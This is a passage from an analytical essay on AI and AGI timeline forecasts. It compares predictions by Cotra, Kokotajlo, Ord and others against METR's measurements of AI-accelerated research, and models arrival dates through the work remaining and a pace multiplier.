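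Cotra points out that discoveries get harder, so AI's help has to grow just to hold research at the doubled pace. The feedback sustains itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the next improvement gets harder to find. So far people remain essential. OpenAI describes them as a core part of its research, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. He adds that METR expects the pace could rise further by default. Infobae reports that METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but that its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment and it has no confidence in that conclusion.

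The AI Futures Project's early dates don't depend on a further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI and predict when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If progress continues at its recent rate, their simplest model puts that point by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model allows for further automation, and its median is February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match today's 1.7-fold speed-up. Adding a lower estimate of the speed-up for last May makes the median later, because AI's contribution would seem to have grown more slowly. All these methods assume that AI's gains on measurable tasks carry over to the judgement a researcher needs to choose good experiments. If they carry over poorly, all the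 dates are too early.

### Which way forecasts have erred

Until AGI exists, forecasts of its arrival can be proved too early but not too late. Moravec's date of 2010 passed without AGI, but nobody can yet show that 2050 is too late. A list of failed AGI predictions will therefore make forecasters look overoptimistic whether or not they are. Forecasts of smaller milestones are a fairer test, because they can already prove too early or too late.

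In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best model would reach a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though the measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. Greenblatt has erred in both directions. He had seen reasonable arguments that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, which they didn't. He then expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

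The AI Futures Project has been comparing the *AI 2027* scenario with events. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated the pace at 70–90%, depending on the measure, and Kokotajlo used 75%. At 65%, a year in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality, and at 75% it takes 16. In November, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario, according to METR's findings. Politics has moved more slowly than the technology. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of that.

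| Forecast | Later evidence | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: a case for eight-hour horizons by August 2025 | Faster progress in 2025, but no large jump | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: overall pace of events | 65–75% of that pace by mid-2026 | Too fast |
| Cotra: 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours within weeks | Probably too slow |
| Greenblatt: AI speeds up progress 1.15–1.3x in 2026 | METR's doubling, mostly due to AI | Probably too slow |
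| Kokotajlo: under 4% chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November 2026 | 1.7x, on his group's reading of METR | Probably too slow |

The last two errors count as little more than one, since both depend on METR's partly redacted report. People who forecast AI full time have expected progress both too early and too late. Broader groups have more often expected it too late. Superforecasters, AI experts and the public all underestimated recent progress, and models soon mastered benchmarks that experts had expected to last. Forecasts for driverless cars were too early, as were many company deadlines. The more common error therefore seems to depend on what people are forecasting. They have more often expected gains in test scores too late and products that must work reliably in the world too early, and AGI needs both kinds of progress.

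The median date in the AI Impacts survey went from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 and then 2042. Forecasters who use evidence well immediately make any revision they can foresee, so the direction of their next one should be unpredictable. Two moves in the same direction therefore suggest that researchers are reacting too slowly to evidence, though each round has different respondents. If so, 2042 is probably still too late.

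The Metaculus forecast shows no such steady drift. Its median wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five in the first half of the decade. The median date then moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026, which lengthened the wait by about a year. This may be partly because the question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so slow progress in robotics delays the date even if AI masters intellectual work.

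Kokotajlo's forecast moved more than a year later in 2025, after *AI 2027* appeared, and then more than a year earlier by April 2026. In August he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 was likely. One would expect someone who follows the evidence without a fixed bias to revise in both directions, but revisions this large also show how much his dates depend on the latest few months of data. Mowshowitz worries that some people are now overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

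### Where the forecasters part

Kokotajlo and his colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Toby Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century. The three forecasts define the goal differently, but that can hardly explain a gap of two decades.

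Interruptions can't explain the gap between the forecasts either. If all three excluded interruptions and were then lengthened by the same 12%, the one-year wait would grow by six weeks, Ord's 12 years by 17 months and the panel's 24 years by almost three years. Stretching one year into 12 would require an *hd* of 11, equivalent to an interruption every year that delayed progress by 11 years each time. Someone who expects AGI next year can therefore agree with Ord about the delays from wars and pandemics and still give a date a decade earlier.

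The forecasters disagree mainly about *W*, the amount of work left, and only partly about the pace multiplier. If Ord's 12 years were all work at today's pace, progress would have to average 12 times that pace to finish in a year. Even the AI Futures Project's full model needs far less acceleration than that, and its simplest model needs no further acceleration.

Kokotajlo estimates the remaining work from measured trends such as time horizons and the speed-up from coding tools. He expects AI to help solve continual learning, so in his forecast that problem adds little to *W*, while research done by AI raises *m*. Ord's *W* is larger because he doubts whether AI can produce rare ideas or shorten the time needed to gain experience. Ord also expects a slowdown from 2027, which would lower *m* at the same time as automated research raises it.

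The panel's median comes without reasons, but LeCun's argument for a late date is clear. If language models are a dead end, rapid progress on them reduces *W* very little, and METR's doubling measures progress on an approach that won't lead to AGI. Naam's argument is easier to defend because it doesn't require language models to be a dead end. If AI improves more slowly at messy work than at tests, forecasters who extrapolate from test scores underestimate *W* even when they get the trend in those scores exactly right.

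The next year will test the early dates better than the late ones. Ord's range leaves perhaps a 5% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2027, compared with about 50% in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. If it came by then, the evidence would favour Kokotajlo's view by about ten to one. If it didn't, the evidence would favour Ord's by only about two to one, and someone evenly split between them would move to roughly 65% on Ord's side. OpenAI's success rates on long research tasks could separate the two views sooner. If agents start to succeed at least 80% of the time on work that takes a person a day, it will be much harder to argue that a decade of work remains.
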